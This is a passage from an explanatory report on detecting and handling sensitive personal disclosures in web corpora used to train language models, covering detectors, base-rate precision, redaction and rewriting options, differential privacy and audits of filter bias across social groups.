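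Australia's privacy regulator takes a stricter view. Under its October 2024 guidance on training generative AI, organisations generally need consent to collect sensitive information, and they cannot infer that consent from a public post. If they collect such information inadvertently and without consent, they generally have to destroy it or delete it from the dataset. The developer would therefore have to remove the cancer forum post, even if its author had deliberately made it public, unless the author consented.

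## Detecting sensitive personal data in billions of documents

The EDPB and Japan's regulator ask developers to delete sensitive disclosures, which means finding them first. Methods that use little enough compute to run on every page can recognise a name, or a subject such as illness. But whether the text discloses anything sensitive about the person depends on how the name and the illness are connected, and working that out usually takes a model that needs more compute.

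### Patterns, keywords and names

Regular expressions need the least computation of any detector. They can find a phone number by its format, without interpreting the text. The builders of Dolma, an earlier open corpus, relied on them because the corpus was so large, according to *Detecting Sensitive Personal Information in Japanese Pre-Training Corpora for Large Language Models*, by Rei Minamoto, Yusuke Oda and Daisuke Kawahara.

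A diagnosis has no fixed format that a filter can search for. Readers learn much the same thing from "Maria Keller has had epilepsy since she was nine" and "Maria's seizures began in primary school", yet the two sentences have almost no words in common. Even an age is hard to detect. Gambarelli, Gangemi and Tripodi (2022), in *Is Your Model Sensitive?*, point out that people may give their age directly, give their year of birth, or mention how old they were in some other year. They sorted 206 kinds of personal data from a standard vocabulary and judged that fixed patterns could easily identify only 30 of them, such as credit card numbers. Another 90, including health, required analysis of the wording.

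Keyword lists come closer to detecting these disclosures. A list of illnesses would match "epilepsy" in the first sentence about Maria, but also in "Epilepsy often begins in childhood", and it would miss the second sentence unless it included "seizures". Every added word catches more disclosures, but also much more text that isn't about a particular person.

Name recognition uses a model trained to mark words that refer to people, based partly on the surrounding words. A filter could then flag any document that contains both a name and a sensitive keyword, but that rule would also flag the encyclopaedia entry on Banting and Best and most newspaper articles about hospitals.

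Several stronger detectors of names and other identifiers came out in 2026. OpenAI's Privacy Filter is free to download and small enough to run on a laptop. It labels each token that is part of a name, an address, an account number or one of five other types of data. In *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026) report 98 per cent recall and 94 per cent precision on a synthetic benchmark, and list preparing training corpora among the filter's uses. *GLiNER2-PII* (2026) presents a multilingual model for the same task, and *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) presents a compact detector for 12 kinds of structured identifier.

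None of the Privacy Filter's eight types covers health, religion, politics or sexual orientation. The filter could help a developer mask Maria Keller's name, but it could not distinguish the page about her epilepsy from other pages that name somebody. De Bourcy and colleagues also warn against treating its output as anonymous.

### Classifiers trained on sensitive text

Researchers have trained classifiers on the GDPR's categories since at least 2022. For *Automatic Detection of Sensitive Data Using Transformer-Based Classifiers*, Petrolini, Cagnoni and Mordonini (2022) collected about 47,500 samples from Reddit. Half were on politics, health, religion or sexuality, taken from forums such as r/mentalhealth and r/exmuslim, and half were on other subjects. Their best classifier for telling sensitive from non-sensitive text reached 97 per cent precision and 93 per cent recall on a test set that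 was also half sensitive.

Those scores measure how well it recognises a subject. Petrolini and colleagues classed a whole document as sensitive if it contained a sentence on a sensitive subject and some personal data, even if the two were unrelated, so their rule would also flag Banting and Best. They chose it to avoid missing disclosures, and acknowledged that it was not the most accurate rule.

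Gambarelli and colleagues tried to train their classifier to use context. Their dataset, SPeDaC, includes 10,675 sentences from English web text. About half are sensitive, and the rest use similar wording without being sensitive. For example, the dataset matches a sentence in which someone says they have suffered from depression since their teens with a general statement that mental illness can be an invisible disability. The best model classified 98.2 per cent of the test sentences correctly.

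This is better evidence that a fairly small model can tell a statement about a person from general text. But the dataset consists of single sentences, where the person is often just "I". On a web page, a person's name may appear thirty sentences away from the mention of their illness. SPeDaC also labels a favourite colour or a tattoo as personal information, so its scores are weak evidence of how well a model detects the legal categories.

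### Language models as judges

A developer can give a language model a written definition of a disclosure and ask it to label documents directly. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) used the GDPR's list in this way to classify notes that ChatGPT had stored about its users. Those notes were already about a known person, but with a web page, the model must also work out whether anyone is identifiable and whose illness the page describes.

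The drawback is the amount of computation, because every token of every page has to pass through billions of parameters. One remedy is to train a small model to imitate a large one. Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) did this in *propella-1* for 18 properties of a document, such as quality and intended audience. Their model has four billion parameters and labels 27 documents a second on one H100, a common data-centre chip. In one run on 3,936 older chips, it labelled about 500 million documents in three and a half hours.

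At the single-chip rate, a language model would take about 32,000 chip-hours to read the 3.15 billion web documents in the *Olmo 3* mix. A university group might not be able to afford that, but it is a small part of the computing needed to train a large model, so it may now be practical to have a language model read an entire corpus.

Only one of the 18 properties concerns personal data, however, and its label is yes or no. The instructions define personal data to include medical information about identifiable people and private individuals' names, email addresses and phone numbers, so a "yes" may mean a patient's diagnosis or a forum member's email address. They do not mention religion, politics or sexual orientation. Idahl and colleagues tested their labels against those of a larger commercial model, not against people's judgments, so any mistakes the two models share would not show up.

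### The Japanese study

Minamoto and colleagues compared detectors that need little compute with ones that need much more, using the same web text. No public collection of sensitive disclosures in Japanese existed, so they first built one. They took a random sample from Common Crawl and narrowed it in steps, using name recognition, two small language models (Swallow and Gemma), and finally gpt-oss-120b, a much larger open model from OpenAI.

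| Step | Texts remaining | Share that were true disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| Sample of web text | 2.61 million | Not measured |
| Texts with a recognised name | 1.06 million | Not measured |
| Flagged by Gemma | 72,262 | 11% |
| Flagged by Swallow | 9,220 | 32% |
| Flagged by both, with Gemma at least 80% confident | 2,373 | 55% |
| Confirmed by gpt-oss-120b | 1,216 | 90%, in a check of 954 |

Keeping only the text that both small models flagged raised precision sharply, because the models often made different mistakes, but it also discarded most of the disclosures. Gemma's flags included about 7,900 disclosures, and only about 1,300 remained after requiring that Swallow also flag the text and that Gemma's confidence be high. That loss is acceptable when collecting training examples, but a privacy filter that worked this way would leave most disclosures in the corpus.

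The 954 texts concerned medical history, crime or disability. The other categories, including creed, had too few examples for training, so Minamoto and colleagues did not test a classifier for religion or political ideology. They added 8,586 negative examples, which were texts that both small models had classified as free of disclosures.

They then trained several fast classifiers. LightGBM combines many small decision trees, and its only input here was how prominent each of 2,000 words was in a text. ModernBERT, a language model with 310 million parameters, processes words in context. They tested both by cross-validation, training on four fifths of the examples, testing on the rest, and repeating until every example had been tested. ModernBERT scored above 95 per cent on both precision and recall, while LightGBM had 89 per cent precision and 81 per cent recall.

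The detectors performed much worse on the corpus itself. Two people checked 50 hits per category for each detector. The hits came from texts that contained recognised names and were not in the labelled dataset. The table shows the average of their judgments over the three categories.

| Detector | True disclosures | Related text | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 22% | 67% | 11% |
| ModernBERT | 46% | 49% | 5% |
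| gpt-oss-120b | 70% | 21% | 9% |

Most of the small classifiers' errors were on "related" text. This category includes general text on the subject, such as an article about disability services, and passages about a particular person whose full name does not appear. Some of those passages would count as disclosures under a broader rule, so the classifiers' precision depends partly on how disclosure is defined.

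Minamoto and colleagues conclude that their classifiers had learned to recognise sensitive subjects but not disclosures of personal information. The negative examples probably encouraged this, because they were texts that two language models had both labelled as containing no sensitive personal data. Such texts are likely to be easy to classify and to include few hard cases, such as articles that name a doctor and discuss a disease. The words that most influenced LightGBM's decisions on medical history included "illness", "hospital" and "cancer", which are as common in health advice as in accounts of someone's illness. For disability, they also included "tournament" and "car".

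The rarity of disclosures would have lowered precision even if the negative examples had been perfect. One in ten training texts was a disclosure, but if Gemma's flags are a fair guide, fewer than one in a hundred of the texts with names were. LightGBM's cross-validation scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 1.1 per cent of the negative examples. At that rate, with 7,900 disclosures among 1.06 million texts, only about 36 per cent of its flags would be right, which is not very far above the observed 22 per cent.

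The better detectors were also much slower. Minamoto and colleagues estimated that LightGBM could process the full Japanese corpus of 184 million texts within a day on eight ordinary processor cores, while ModernBERT would take more than a month on eight graphics chips. They had not optimised either detector, so these figures are rough.

The proposed filter has two stages. A fast classifier would first find all the text about illness, crime or disability, which it does well. A stronger model would then read only those texts and separate the personal disclosures from the rest.

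### Why most flags are wrong when disclosures are rare

A hypothetical corpus of 100 million documents shows why the second stage matters. Suppose 0.05 per cent of the documents, or 50,000, contain a sensitive disclosure, and a detector finds 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other documents. These rates are close to LightGBM's in cross-validation.

The detector finds 45,000 disclosures. It also wrongly flags 999,500 documents, which is 1 per cent of the 99.95 million that contain no disclosure. As a result, 4.3 per cent of its about 1.04 million flags are correct.

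In general, if *p* is prevalence, *r* is recall and *f* is the share of other documents wrongly flagged:

precision = *p* × *r* ÷ (*p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

When *p* is tiny, lowering *f* can improve precision much more than raising recall can. For half of its flags to be correct, this detector could flag at most about one in 2,200 of the documents without a disclosure. Raising its recall to 100 per cent would increase precision to only 4.8 per cent. Precision also depends on prevalence. If 0.3 per cent of documents contained a disclosure, as the Japanese sample suggests, the same detector would have a precision of 21 per cent.

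Suppose a second model checks the 1.04 million flagged documents and confirms 90 per cent of the real disclosures. The share of confirmed documents that contain real disclosures then depends on how many of the wrong flags it also confirms.

| | After the first stage | Second stage confirms 10% of wrong flags | Second stage confirms 1% of wrong flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents flagged | 1,044,500 | 140,450 | 50,495 |
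| True disclosures among them | 45,000 | 40,500 | 40,500 |
| Precision | 4.3% | 29% | 80% |
| Disclosures missed so far | 5,000 | 9,500 | 9,500 |

Judging by the Japanese figures, 10 per cent seems realistic for an open model. Of the 2,373 texts that reached gpt-oss-120b, about 1,070 were wrong flags, and the model seems to have confirmed about 120 of these, or 11 per cent. The estimate is rough because the number of wrong flags comes from a check of only 100 texts. The wrong flags had also already misled two other models, so they were probably harder than most of LightGBM's mistakes would be.

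A developer has to measure the second model's error rate on documents that the first stage has flagged, because the model may make more mistakes on them than on random documents. Random documents include recipes and football scores, which almost any model can distinguish from a medical history. The first stage removes these easy cases and passes on the difficult ones.

At the speed that Idahl and colleagues report, processing all 100 million documents would take about 1,030 hours on one H100, while processing only the flagged ones would take about 11 hours. A developer could use some of the saved time to run a larger and more accurate second model.

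The second stage cannot recover anything the first stage missed, so the first stage should favour recall. Minamoto and colleagues combined LightGBM with another fast classifier and flagged a text if either classifier did. After tuning, this raised recall from 86 to 91 per cent, while precision fell from 88 to 85 per cent. But both recall figures cover only the kinds of disclosure that the language models found when creating the dataset. If those models consistently missed a kind of disclosure, the classifiers did not learn to detect it and the test did not check for it.

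### Other languages, missing names and hints

In the Japanese pipeline, 1.55 million of the 2.61 million sampled texts never reached a language model because the name recogniser found no name in them. This kind of filter depends on name recognition, which works far better in some languages than in others.

de Bourcy and colleagues tested OpenAI's filter on simple sentences that announced the kind of identifier before giving it. Recall was 96 per cent in English but only 72 per cent in Turkish, Indonesian and Arabic. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, ran the same model on 32 benchmarks in 14 languages. Its reported average was 0.78 for email addresses and 0.40 for names on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. On a multilingual collection of encyclopaedic and news text, its score for names was 0.40 in English, 0.04 in Persian and 0.03 in Ukrainian.

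Some of those low scores may result from the filter's design, since OpenAI built it to find private people and encyclopaedic text often names famous ones. But that does not explain why Ukrainian scored so far below English. Uppala suspects gaps in the training data, and found that a little local data can help a lot. In French, German and Spanish customer-support text, another model outperformed OpenAI's after training on just 100 labelled examples. Even within a single language, a filter may protect some groups less than others if it recognises their names less reliably.

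Some disclosures contain no name. The forum post by "quietheron" identifies its author as Tarrow's only dentist, but a name-based filter would rule it out as a disclosure at the first step. *Beyond Direct Identifiers* (2026) suggests having a language model list the details a text gives about any person, such as location, age or health. The model includes only details for which official statistics show how common they are, so that a program can then estimate how many people fit the description.

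For example, suppose a post comes from a 34-year-old woman who works as a nurse in a town of 20,000. If half the residents are women, 1.3 per cent of those are 34, and 3 per cent of women that age are nurses, about four people fit. An illness mentioned in the post would be nearly as exposed as if she had signed it. Multiplying the shares assumes that the traits are independent, which is often false, and the statistics cannot cover a detail such as a distinctive tattoo. The method also needs a capable model to read every candidate page, and choosing the candidates takes more computation when there are no names to search for.

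A text may also imply a sensitive fact without stating it. *QuasiLeak-Bench* (2026) tests detectors on 5,000 artificial English messages containing clues that reveal little until they are combined. In one, a guest asks a host for a fridge that stays cold, a juice box by the bed and the grams of carbohydrate in each meal, which together suggest diabetes. Presidio, GLiNER2-PII and OpenAI's filter each found fewer than 1 per cent of the required clues. This is unsurprising, since they were designed to detect explicit identifiers.

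Larger language models did much better, and a small one with four billion parameters improved from 8 to 80 points out of 100 after training on the task, scoring slightly higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model given only instructions and a few examples. On a set of 200 messages, four human reviewers working without help scored 23, while Claude Opus 5 scored 60. If reviewers are equally poor at spotting hints in web pages, hand-checked samples will undercount implied disclosures, and developers will overestimate the share their detectors find.

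The test is a limited guide to web text because each message was written around planted clues and the detectors received the sender's true profile. A web filter has no such profile, so it would have to infer the illness from the text alone.

### When a detector becomes a search tool

A program that finds sensitive disclosures for deletion can find them just as well for a blackmailer, or for the police in a country that punishes homosexuality. Common Crawl's archive is public, so anyone with a good detector and enough computing power could compile a list of named people and their illnesses or sexual orientations. Many of these people are protected because their information is hard to find, and such a list would remove that protection.

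Researchers have dealt with this risk in different ways. Gambarelli and colleagues require anyone who downloads SPeDaC to sign an agreement to use it for ethical research. Minamoto and colleagues are keeping their labelled texts private and say they will be very cautious about releasing the classifier. Idahl and colleagues released their models and more than three billion labels. They acknowledge people could use the labels to locate private content, but argue that leaving out the source documents limits the danger.

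That argument is weak because each label comes with the document's identifier so that developers can match it to the original corpus. Anyone can therefore select health-sector documents marked as containing personal data and look up their text. Most of the results would be harmless, but someone looking for sensitive data would have far fewer documents to search.

Withholding a specialised classifier offers only modest protection, because anyone can download gpt-oss-120b. In the Japanese study, that model had no special training for the task, yet 70 per cent of the hits that were checked were real disclosures. A fast classifier mainly makes such a search cheaper, which matters most to people who could not otherwise afford to search a whole corpus.

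The list of confirmed disclosures is more dangerous than the detector, because an abuser who obtains it does not have to search for them. A developer can restrict access to the list and delete it once the filtering is finished. Publishing the filtered corpus is also risky if the original pages are still in a public archive, since anyone can compare the two and see what was removed. The removed documents would be mostly general text about illness or religion if the filter were crude, but a more precise filter would make them closer to a list of the people it was supposed to protect.

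## Choosing what to do with the text a detector flags

The simplest policy is to delete every flagged document, but when most flags are wrong, this mostly removes harmless text. The damage from each mistake depends on how much text the developer deletes, which can be anything from a single name to a whole website.

### Excluding whole websites

Excluding sites is the only option that prevents collection, because a crawler can check an address against a blocklist before it fetches the page. The check takes almost no computation, and excluding a site also keeps out disclosures that a detector would miss.

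Published blocklists mostly target adult content and spam. In *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus*, Abadji, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues (2022) checked their own corpus, OSCAR, against a list that schools use to control internet access. The list's adult section has about 3.7 million entries, and its maintainer updates it two or three times a week. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a corpus built by banning 4.6 million domains and scoring other web addresses by the words in them. Li and colleagues adopted RefinedWeb's filtering rules for their baseline corpus.

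RefinedWeb identified adult pages by URL alone because content classifiers tend to remove too much text from minorities, and word lists remove too much legal and medical text. That evidence comes from filters for toxic and sexual content, but a privacy filter could plausibly make similar mistakes.

A privacy blocklist would need different entries, such as sites that repost voter rolls or publish stolen records. These sites contain hardly anything else, so excluding them loses little useful text. Cancer forums are harder to decide on, because patients' accounts are valuable but the EDPB, in its draft, tells developers to exclude sites that structurally contain sensitive data. Excluding a whole newspaper to remove one story about a teenager would discard far too much other text. Blocking a site also doesn't remove copies of its pages on other sites.

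Abadji and colleagues used their blocklist to label pages rather than delete them, so that each user of the corpus could decide what to remove. That works well for adult content, but publishing labels for sensitive disclosures would make those disclosures easy to search for.

### Dropping the document or cutting the passage

Dropping a flagged document removes the personal disclosure along with all the other text. *Olmo 3* reduced this loss by keeping types of PDF that are meant for the public. That rule would work less well on web pages, because news stories and online gossip about a neighbour's illness are both meant for the public. Checking only the first page, as *Olmo 3* did, would also miss a patient named on a later page.

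*Dolma* (2024) describes the open corpus of that name, whose pipeline drops a web document if it contains six or more email addresses, phone numbers or IP addresses, and masks these identifiers if there are five or fewer. The pipeline dropped 0.001 per cent of documents and masked identifiers in 0.02 per cent. A page with many contact details is probably a list that a model can learn little from. But the number of identifiers is a poor guide to sensitivity, since one name beside a diagnosis is enough to reveal someone's medical condition.

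Because Reddit posts are often short, Dolma excludes any post containing one of these identifiers. It also excludes posts that their authors had deleted, which respects the decision to withdraw the text and requires no detector.

A developer can cut only the flagged passage and keep the rest of the page. Removing either the identifying details or the sensitive information is enough. The Dolma engineers cut individual sentences that classifiers had scored as hateful or sexual. A permissive threshold removed 5.5 to 7.3 per cent of the text, and a strict one removed 29.1 to 34.9 per cent. Those figures don't measure disclosures, but a developer who cuts sentences for privacy would face a similar choice of threshold.

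Removing only the flagged text can leave the document incoherent or fail to hide the information. Deleting the sentence that gives a man's diagnosis from an article about his schizophrenia may leave a description of his medication in the next paragraph. Abadji and colleagues also worried about coherence when they decided against removing duplicate lines from most of their corpus, because deleting identical replies could make a forum discussion meaningless.

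### Masking and replacing identifiers

Masking removes less text than cutting, and pipelines differ in what they substitute for the masked text. Dolma's pipeline inserts a marker naming the type of data. *The German Commons* uses generic replacements and publishes a list of them so that later users can find and replace them. *GlotCC* (2024), which presents a corpus for minority languages, replaces email addresses with obviously fake ones but leaves phone numbers in place, because the patterns for finding them produce too many false matches.

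In *Common Corpus*, a dataset of two trillion tokens of openly licensed and out-of-copyright text, Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) replaced phone numbers, email addresses, bank account numbers and similar details with fictitious but realistic values. They were concerned that deleting the details or replacing them with markers could make a model worse at handling text that contains real ones. Presidio alone had found only 55 to 60 per cent of the texts with phone numbers, and adding their own patterns raised this to 85 per cent.

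None of these four pipelines lists names among the data it masks, so "Maria Keller has had epilepsy since she was nine" would pass through all of them unchanged. Extending realistic replacements to names could change "Maria Keller" to "Anna Schmidt", and the corpus would then attribute epilepsy to a name that many real people have. Numbered placeholders avoid this and still let a model distinguish the people in a story.

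Removing every name from a text often leaves the person identifiable. "[NAME], 17, of Harrow Bay High, took tickets at the door of the county's Queer Youth Ball" would still identify Dana Whitlock to much of the school. A stranger who saw that sentence in a model's output could search for its exact words and find the original story. The dentist's forum post contains no real name, so a name filter would leave the author's town, job and illness in place. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) cites several earlier studies for the view that simple anonymisation doesn't protect people enough.

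Masking can also remove names that a model needs to learn. In *Generative Data Refinement*, Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested this with 10,000 descriptions of invented companies. Each description included the current chief executive's name, which counted as public, and the incoming one's name, which counted as private. The researchers trained small models on three versions of the text and then asked them questions about it.

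| Training text | Public facts answered correctly | Private facts answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 32% | 26% |
| Redacted with a commercial detector | 0% | 0% |
| Rewritten by a language model | 25% | 0% |

The commercial detector flagged people's names whether or not the information was private. Removing all such names from a web corpus would take Banting and Best out of the history of insulin and Owen Marsh out of the record of his vote. A model could still learn that somebody voted against the budget, but not who. Exempting a list of public figures would help, but a private person with diabetes could have the same name as someone on the list.

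### Rewriting the text with a language model

Jiang and colleagues propose instead giving each document to a language model and instructing it to remove private information and keep everything else. The developer then trains on the rewritten version. The dentist's post might become "Second round of chemo for my bowel cancer, so I'm off work until March." Unlike masking, rewriting can remove a revealing combination of details and still leave a natural sentence.

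On more than 20,000 test sentences covering 108 types of identifier, the method had 99 per cent recall and 80 per cent precision, compared with 53 and 52 per cent for the commercial detector. But the test was fairly easy. Most of the identifiers consisted entirely of digits, and the model that did the rewriting, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had also written the sentences around them. The scores are therefore little evidence of whether it would notice that Tarrow has only one dentist. Jiang and colleagues leave to future work private information that readers could infer from a single document or by combining several.

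The main reported failure is needless rewriting. In a test on 1.2 million lines of code, the model often replaced placeholders that were already safe and occasionally changed a variable's name, which can break a program. Software can catch many of those errors in code, but no comparable check would catch a changed date or dosage in a patient's account.

Rewriting flagged text with a single model could also make millions of writers sound alike. Jiang and colleagues used a model to remove toxic content from 100,000 pairs of messages from the forum 4chan. The rewritten messages were about as varied as the originals, and much more varied than conversations the same model generated from scratch. This is encouraging, though removing toxic content is a different task from removing personal details.

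In the worst case, rewriting a dataset takes about a third of the computation needed to train a model on it. If a detector flagged 1 per cent of a corpus, and those documents were of average length, rewriting only those documents would take about 0.3 per cent of the computation needed for training. Using a smaller model for the rewriting can reduce this further. After training on 10,000 examples, a model with eight billion parameters outperformed Gemini 1.5 Pro on the same test.

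### Keeping the text and limiting memorisation

A developer can also leave a disclosure in the corpus and make the model less likely to memorise it. The usual first step is to remove duplicates. The choice of deduplication method seems to matter little for model quality, as Li and colleagues compared two methods and found scores within 0.2 points of each other.

Deduplication misses many repeated disclosures. The *Olmo 3* pipeline removes repeated passages only if they are at least 500 bytes long, or roughly 80 words, so a one-sentence diagnosis can remain in fifty articles. It also leaves at least one copy of everything. The engineers later repeated the best-written documents up to seven times because this improved the model. A well-written disclosure could therefore appear seven times in the training data even after deduplication had removed its other copies. A developer could avoid this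 by never repeating a flagged document.

Differential privacy gives a mathematical limit on how much any single record can affect a model. Let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that differ in one record, *A* a training procedure that involves some randomness, and *S* any set of models it could produce. The procedure is differentially private if

P(*A*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*A*(*D′*) ∈ *S*) + δ

for every such *D*, *D′* and *S*. In other words, adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, plus a tiny allowance δ. The smaller ε is, the stronger the protection. To achieve this, the training algorithm calculates how each example would change the model's parameters, caps the size of that change, and adds random noise to the total.

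In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) used this method throughout the training of a Google model with one billion parameters, with an ε of 2 and a δ of about one in nine billion. Since e² is about 7.4, including the post could raise the chance of a sentence about the dentist appearing from one in a million to at most about 7.4 in a million. The researchers also gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no memorisation, whereas every earlier Gemma model trained without differential privacy had shown some.

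The guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens and treats repeated sequences as separate records. Some documents appeared up to seven times in VaultGemma's training mix. For seven copies, the general formula replaces ε with 7ε, so the limit becomes e^14, or about 1.2 million, which guarantees hardly any protection. The real risk may be much lower, but the guarantee no longer rules out a high one. As Jiang and colleagues point out, differential privacy does not protect a secret that appears in many records. A rumour about someone's HIV status that had spread across a town's forums would be one such secret.

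Training with differential privacy also makes models considerably worse. VaultGemma scored 11 per cent on a general-knowledge quiz, against 40 per cent for Gemma 3, a conventional model of similar size. Sinha and colleagues judge VaultGemma comparable to conventional models from about five years earlier. Ramesh and colleagues had both models write encyclopaedia articles on scientific topics and used a program to check the claims. The program rated 39.5 per cent of VaultGemma's claims correct, against 50.4 per cent of Gemma 3's.

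In another experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained a small model on invented facts. With ε at 13 or below, it learned none of them, even those that appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data. VaultGemma did learn some facts with a stricter ε, probably because it averaged the noise over about half a million sequences at a time. The method cannot distinguish rare facts that should stay private from rare facts that people need, such as how an obscure councillor voted. Ramesh and colleagues also found that models trained this way tend to give false information where they have not learned the truth, so a model asked about a named person might invent an illness or a religion.

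Limiting memorisation does not meet a legal duty to delete sensitive data, because the developer still collects and processes it. Sinha and colleagues filtered out certain personal information before training rather than relying on differential privacy alone.

### Whether removing personal data harms models

Developers have a commercial reason to keep as much text as possible. *GDPR & AI*, an unsigned position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, claims that excluding, masking or filtering out personal data can hinder a model's understanding of language and harm its output. The paper also asks regulators to interpret the GDPR's restrictions on sensitive data more loosely, which would benefit companies that train models. It gives no measurements, but it does give a plausible example in which a filter for one kind of identifier also removed numerical coordinates that a model needed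 to understand geometry. Phone-number detectors have also mistaken other strings of digits for phone numbers.

Evidence on how removing or masking identifiers affects model performance is limited. *Dolma* reports that performance did not differ between removing identifiers and replacing them with markers, which the engineers expected because so little text was affected. *DarkBERT* (Jin, Jang and colleagues, 2023) compared two versions of a model, one trained on raw text from the dark web and the other on text with identifiers masked or removed. The tests involved sorting pages by activity, such as drugs or gambling. The versions scored 80.01 and 79.98 on one test, and 94.25 and 94.29 on the other. However, the cleaned text also had fewer duplicates and a different balance of topics, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of masking. The tests also did not require the model to know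 who anyone is.

Losses are larger when the task depends on names. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that replacing names in test material lowered the average score of a large model, Qwen2.5-72B, by 6.9 percentage points and a weaker model's by 2.3. The worst results came from a test that required models to combine information from retrieved documents. But the experiment changed the tests, not the training data, so it does not show what a model would lose by learning from masked text.

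The company experiment is more relevant because redacting names from the training text left the model unable to answer any question about public facts. Developers are therefore right that removing every name would damage a model. None of these studies removed only sensitive disclosures, which may occur in about 0.3 per cent of web documents if the Japanese estimate is a fair guide. Removing so little text would probably not lower a model's general scores, though it could affect performance on particular subjects.

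### The six test passages

The table shows what each option would do to the six test passages.

| Passage | Exclude the site | Drop the document | Cut the passage | Mask names | Rewrite | Keep and limit memorisation | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dana Whitlock at the Queer Youth Ball | Loses a newspaper | Loses the report of the ball | Loses one sentence | Leaves her age and school | "A student took tickets at the ball" | Leaves her name and the hint | Rewrite |
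| 2. Rabbi Miriam Adler's biography | Loses the whole site | Loses the biography | Loses the biography | Leaves her synagogue | Has to hide her profession | Keeps it intact | Keep |
| 3. The dentist's post on a cancer forum | Loses every patient's account | Loses one account | Works if only the town and job go | Leaves the town and job | "I'm off work until March" | Leaves the dentist identifiable | Rewrite |
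| 4. Encyclopaedia entry on diabetes | Loses an encyclopaedia | Loses the entry | Loses the history of insulin | Loses Banting and Best | Should change nothing | Keeps it intact | Keep |
| 5. Petition for the asylum hostel | Loses other petitions | Loses the argument | Works if only the names go | Leaves 403 placeholders | "Signed by about 400 people" | Leaves 403 people's opinions | Cut the names |
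| 6. Owen Marsh's vote on the budget | Loses a newspaper | Loses the report | Loses the vote | Leaves his party and seat | Has to hide his name or party | Keeps it intact | Keep |

Rewriting is best for the post about Dana and the dentist because only a few details cause the harm and the rest is worth keeping. The rewritten post should also omit the username "quietheron", which could lead readers to the author's other posts. Cutting the sentence about the practice would be almost as good, without the risk of a model inventing something. Both options are suitable only if the developer may lawfully collect posts from the forum.

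A program can delete the petition's signatures, except any councillor's, without using a language model. The encyclopaedia entry discloses nothing, so ignoring that flag is the right response.

The texts about Rabbi Adler and Owen Marsh should stay in the corpus because the sensitive information is part of each person's public role, and neither text would be much use without it. Under the GDPR, the developer would still need an exception to process it.

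Nobody can make these decisions one by one for millions of documents, but the notes that annotators add to each label could support default rules. A program could keep information relevant to a person's public office, cut long lists of private individuals, and send other disclosures to a rewriting model. It could drop any page that contains leaked records, since the rest of the page is rarely worth saving.

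A developer who lacks the resources to rewrite flagged text could drop Dana's story and the dentist's post without making the model worse. But dropping every post in which a patient gives their town and job would remove much of what patients write about living with an illness.

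## Checking whose text and which subjects a filter removes

A filter that works well on average can still delete much more text about some groups than about others. Developers can check for this by comparing removal rates, the share of each group's text that the filter deletes. Nearly all published comparisons concern filters for toxicity, sexual content or quality, so they are only indirect evidence about filters for sensitive disclosures.

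### How to compare removal rates

An audit starts with a random sample of the unfiltered corpus and a record of what the filter would remove from it. The auditor then finds the text that mentions each group. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) used 22 search patterns for words such as "lesbian", "Muslim" and "African American".

Keywords for social groups often match text about something else. When Hong, Agnew and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, ran the same patterns on CommonPool's image captions, "white" and "black" mostly described clothes, so the team left both words out of the analysis. In a later privacy audit of CommonPool, Hong and colleagues counted "African" or "Indian" only where the word described a person rather than a region. Even careful checking leaves some errors. *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (2026)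 describes a collection of social media posts about social groups, from which the builders removed irrelevant matches. Two raters then checked 700 of the remaining comments. Both accepted 93.9 per cent as relevant, and both rejected 3.3 per cent.

Guessing people's groups from their names is riskier. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) warns that errors often concentrate in the groups researchers want to count, and that some tools give no label for certain names. If those names belong mostly to one group, the comparison leaves out much of that group.

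The auditor next divides one group's removal rate by another's. For example, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, found that a list of sexual words removed 4.2 per cent of mentions of Western women and 2.3 per cent of mentions of Western men, a ratio of 1.8. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two removal rates, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ the numbers of mentions, the 95 per cent interval for the ratio is approximately

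(*p*₁ ÷ *p*₂) × e^(±1.96 × √((1 − *p*₁) ÷ (*n*₁ × *p*₁) + (1 − *p*₂) ÷ (*n*₂ × *p*₂)))

An average sample in that study had about 22,200 mentions of Western women and 85,300 of Western men, which gives an interval of 1.7 to 2.0 for the ratio. This interval is too narrow if many of the removed mentions come from the same page. Auditors can get a more realistic interval by repeatedly redrawing whole documents from the sample and recalculating the ratio each time.

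A ratio can also make a small difference look large. A toxicity classifier in the same study removed 0.9 per cent of mentions of Western women and 0.3 per cent of mentions of Western men. The ratio is 3, but the corpus keeps more than 99 per cent of the mentions of each group. An auditor should therefore report the rates along with the ratio.

Someone has to read a sample of the removed text, because a high removal rate doesn't show whether the filter was wrong. In *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021) used a language model to find documents that resembled racist or nationalist statements. Eleven people labelled a sample. Of the documents proposed for removal, they judged 9 per cent harmful and 83 per cent harmless. Another 6 per cent discussed harmful views without endorsing them, or argued against them.

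The audit also creates a privacy risk, because its working files record which texts concern gay people or Muslims. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) describes a system that measures fairness across racial groups using estimated probabilities and privacy protections, to avoid exposing anyone's race. An auditor of web text can reduce the risk by keeping only the totals once the comparison is finished.

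### Text about a group and text by its members

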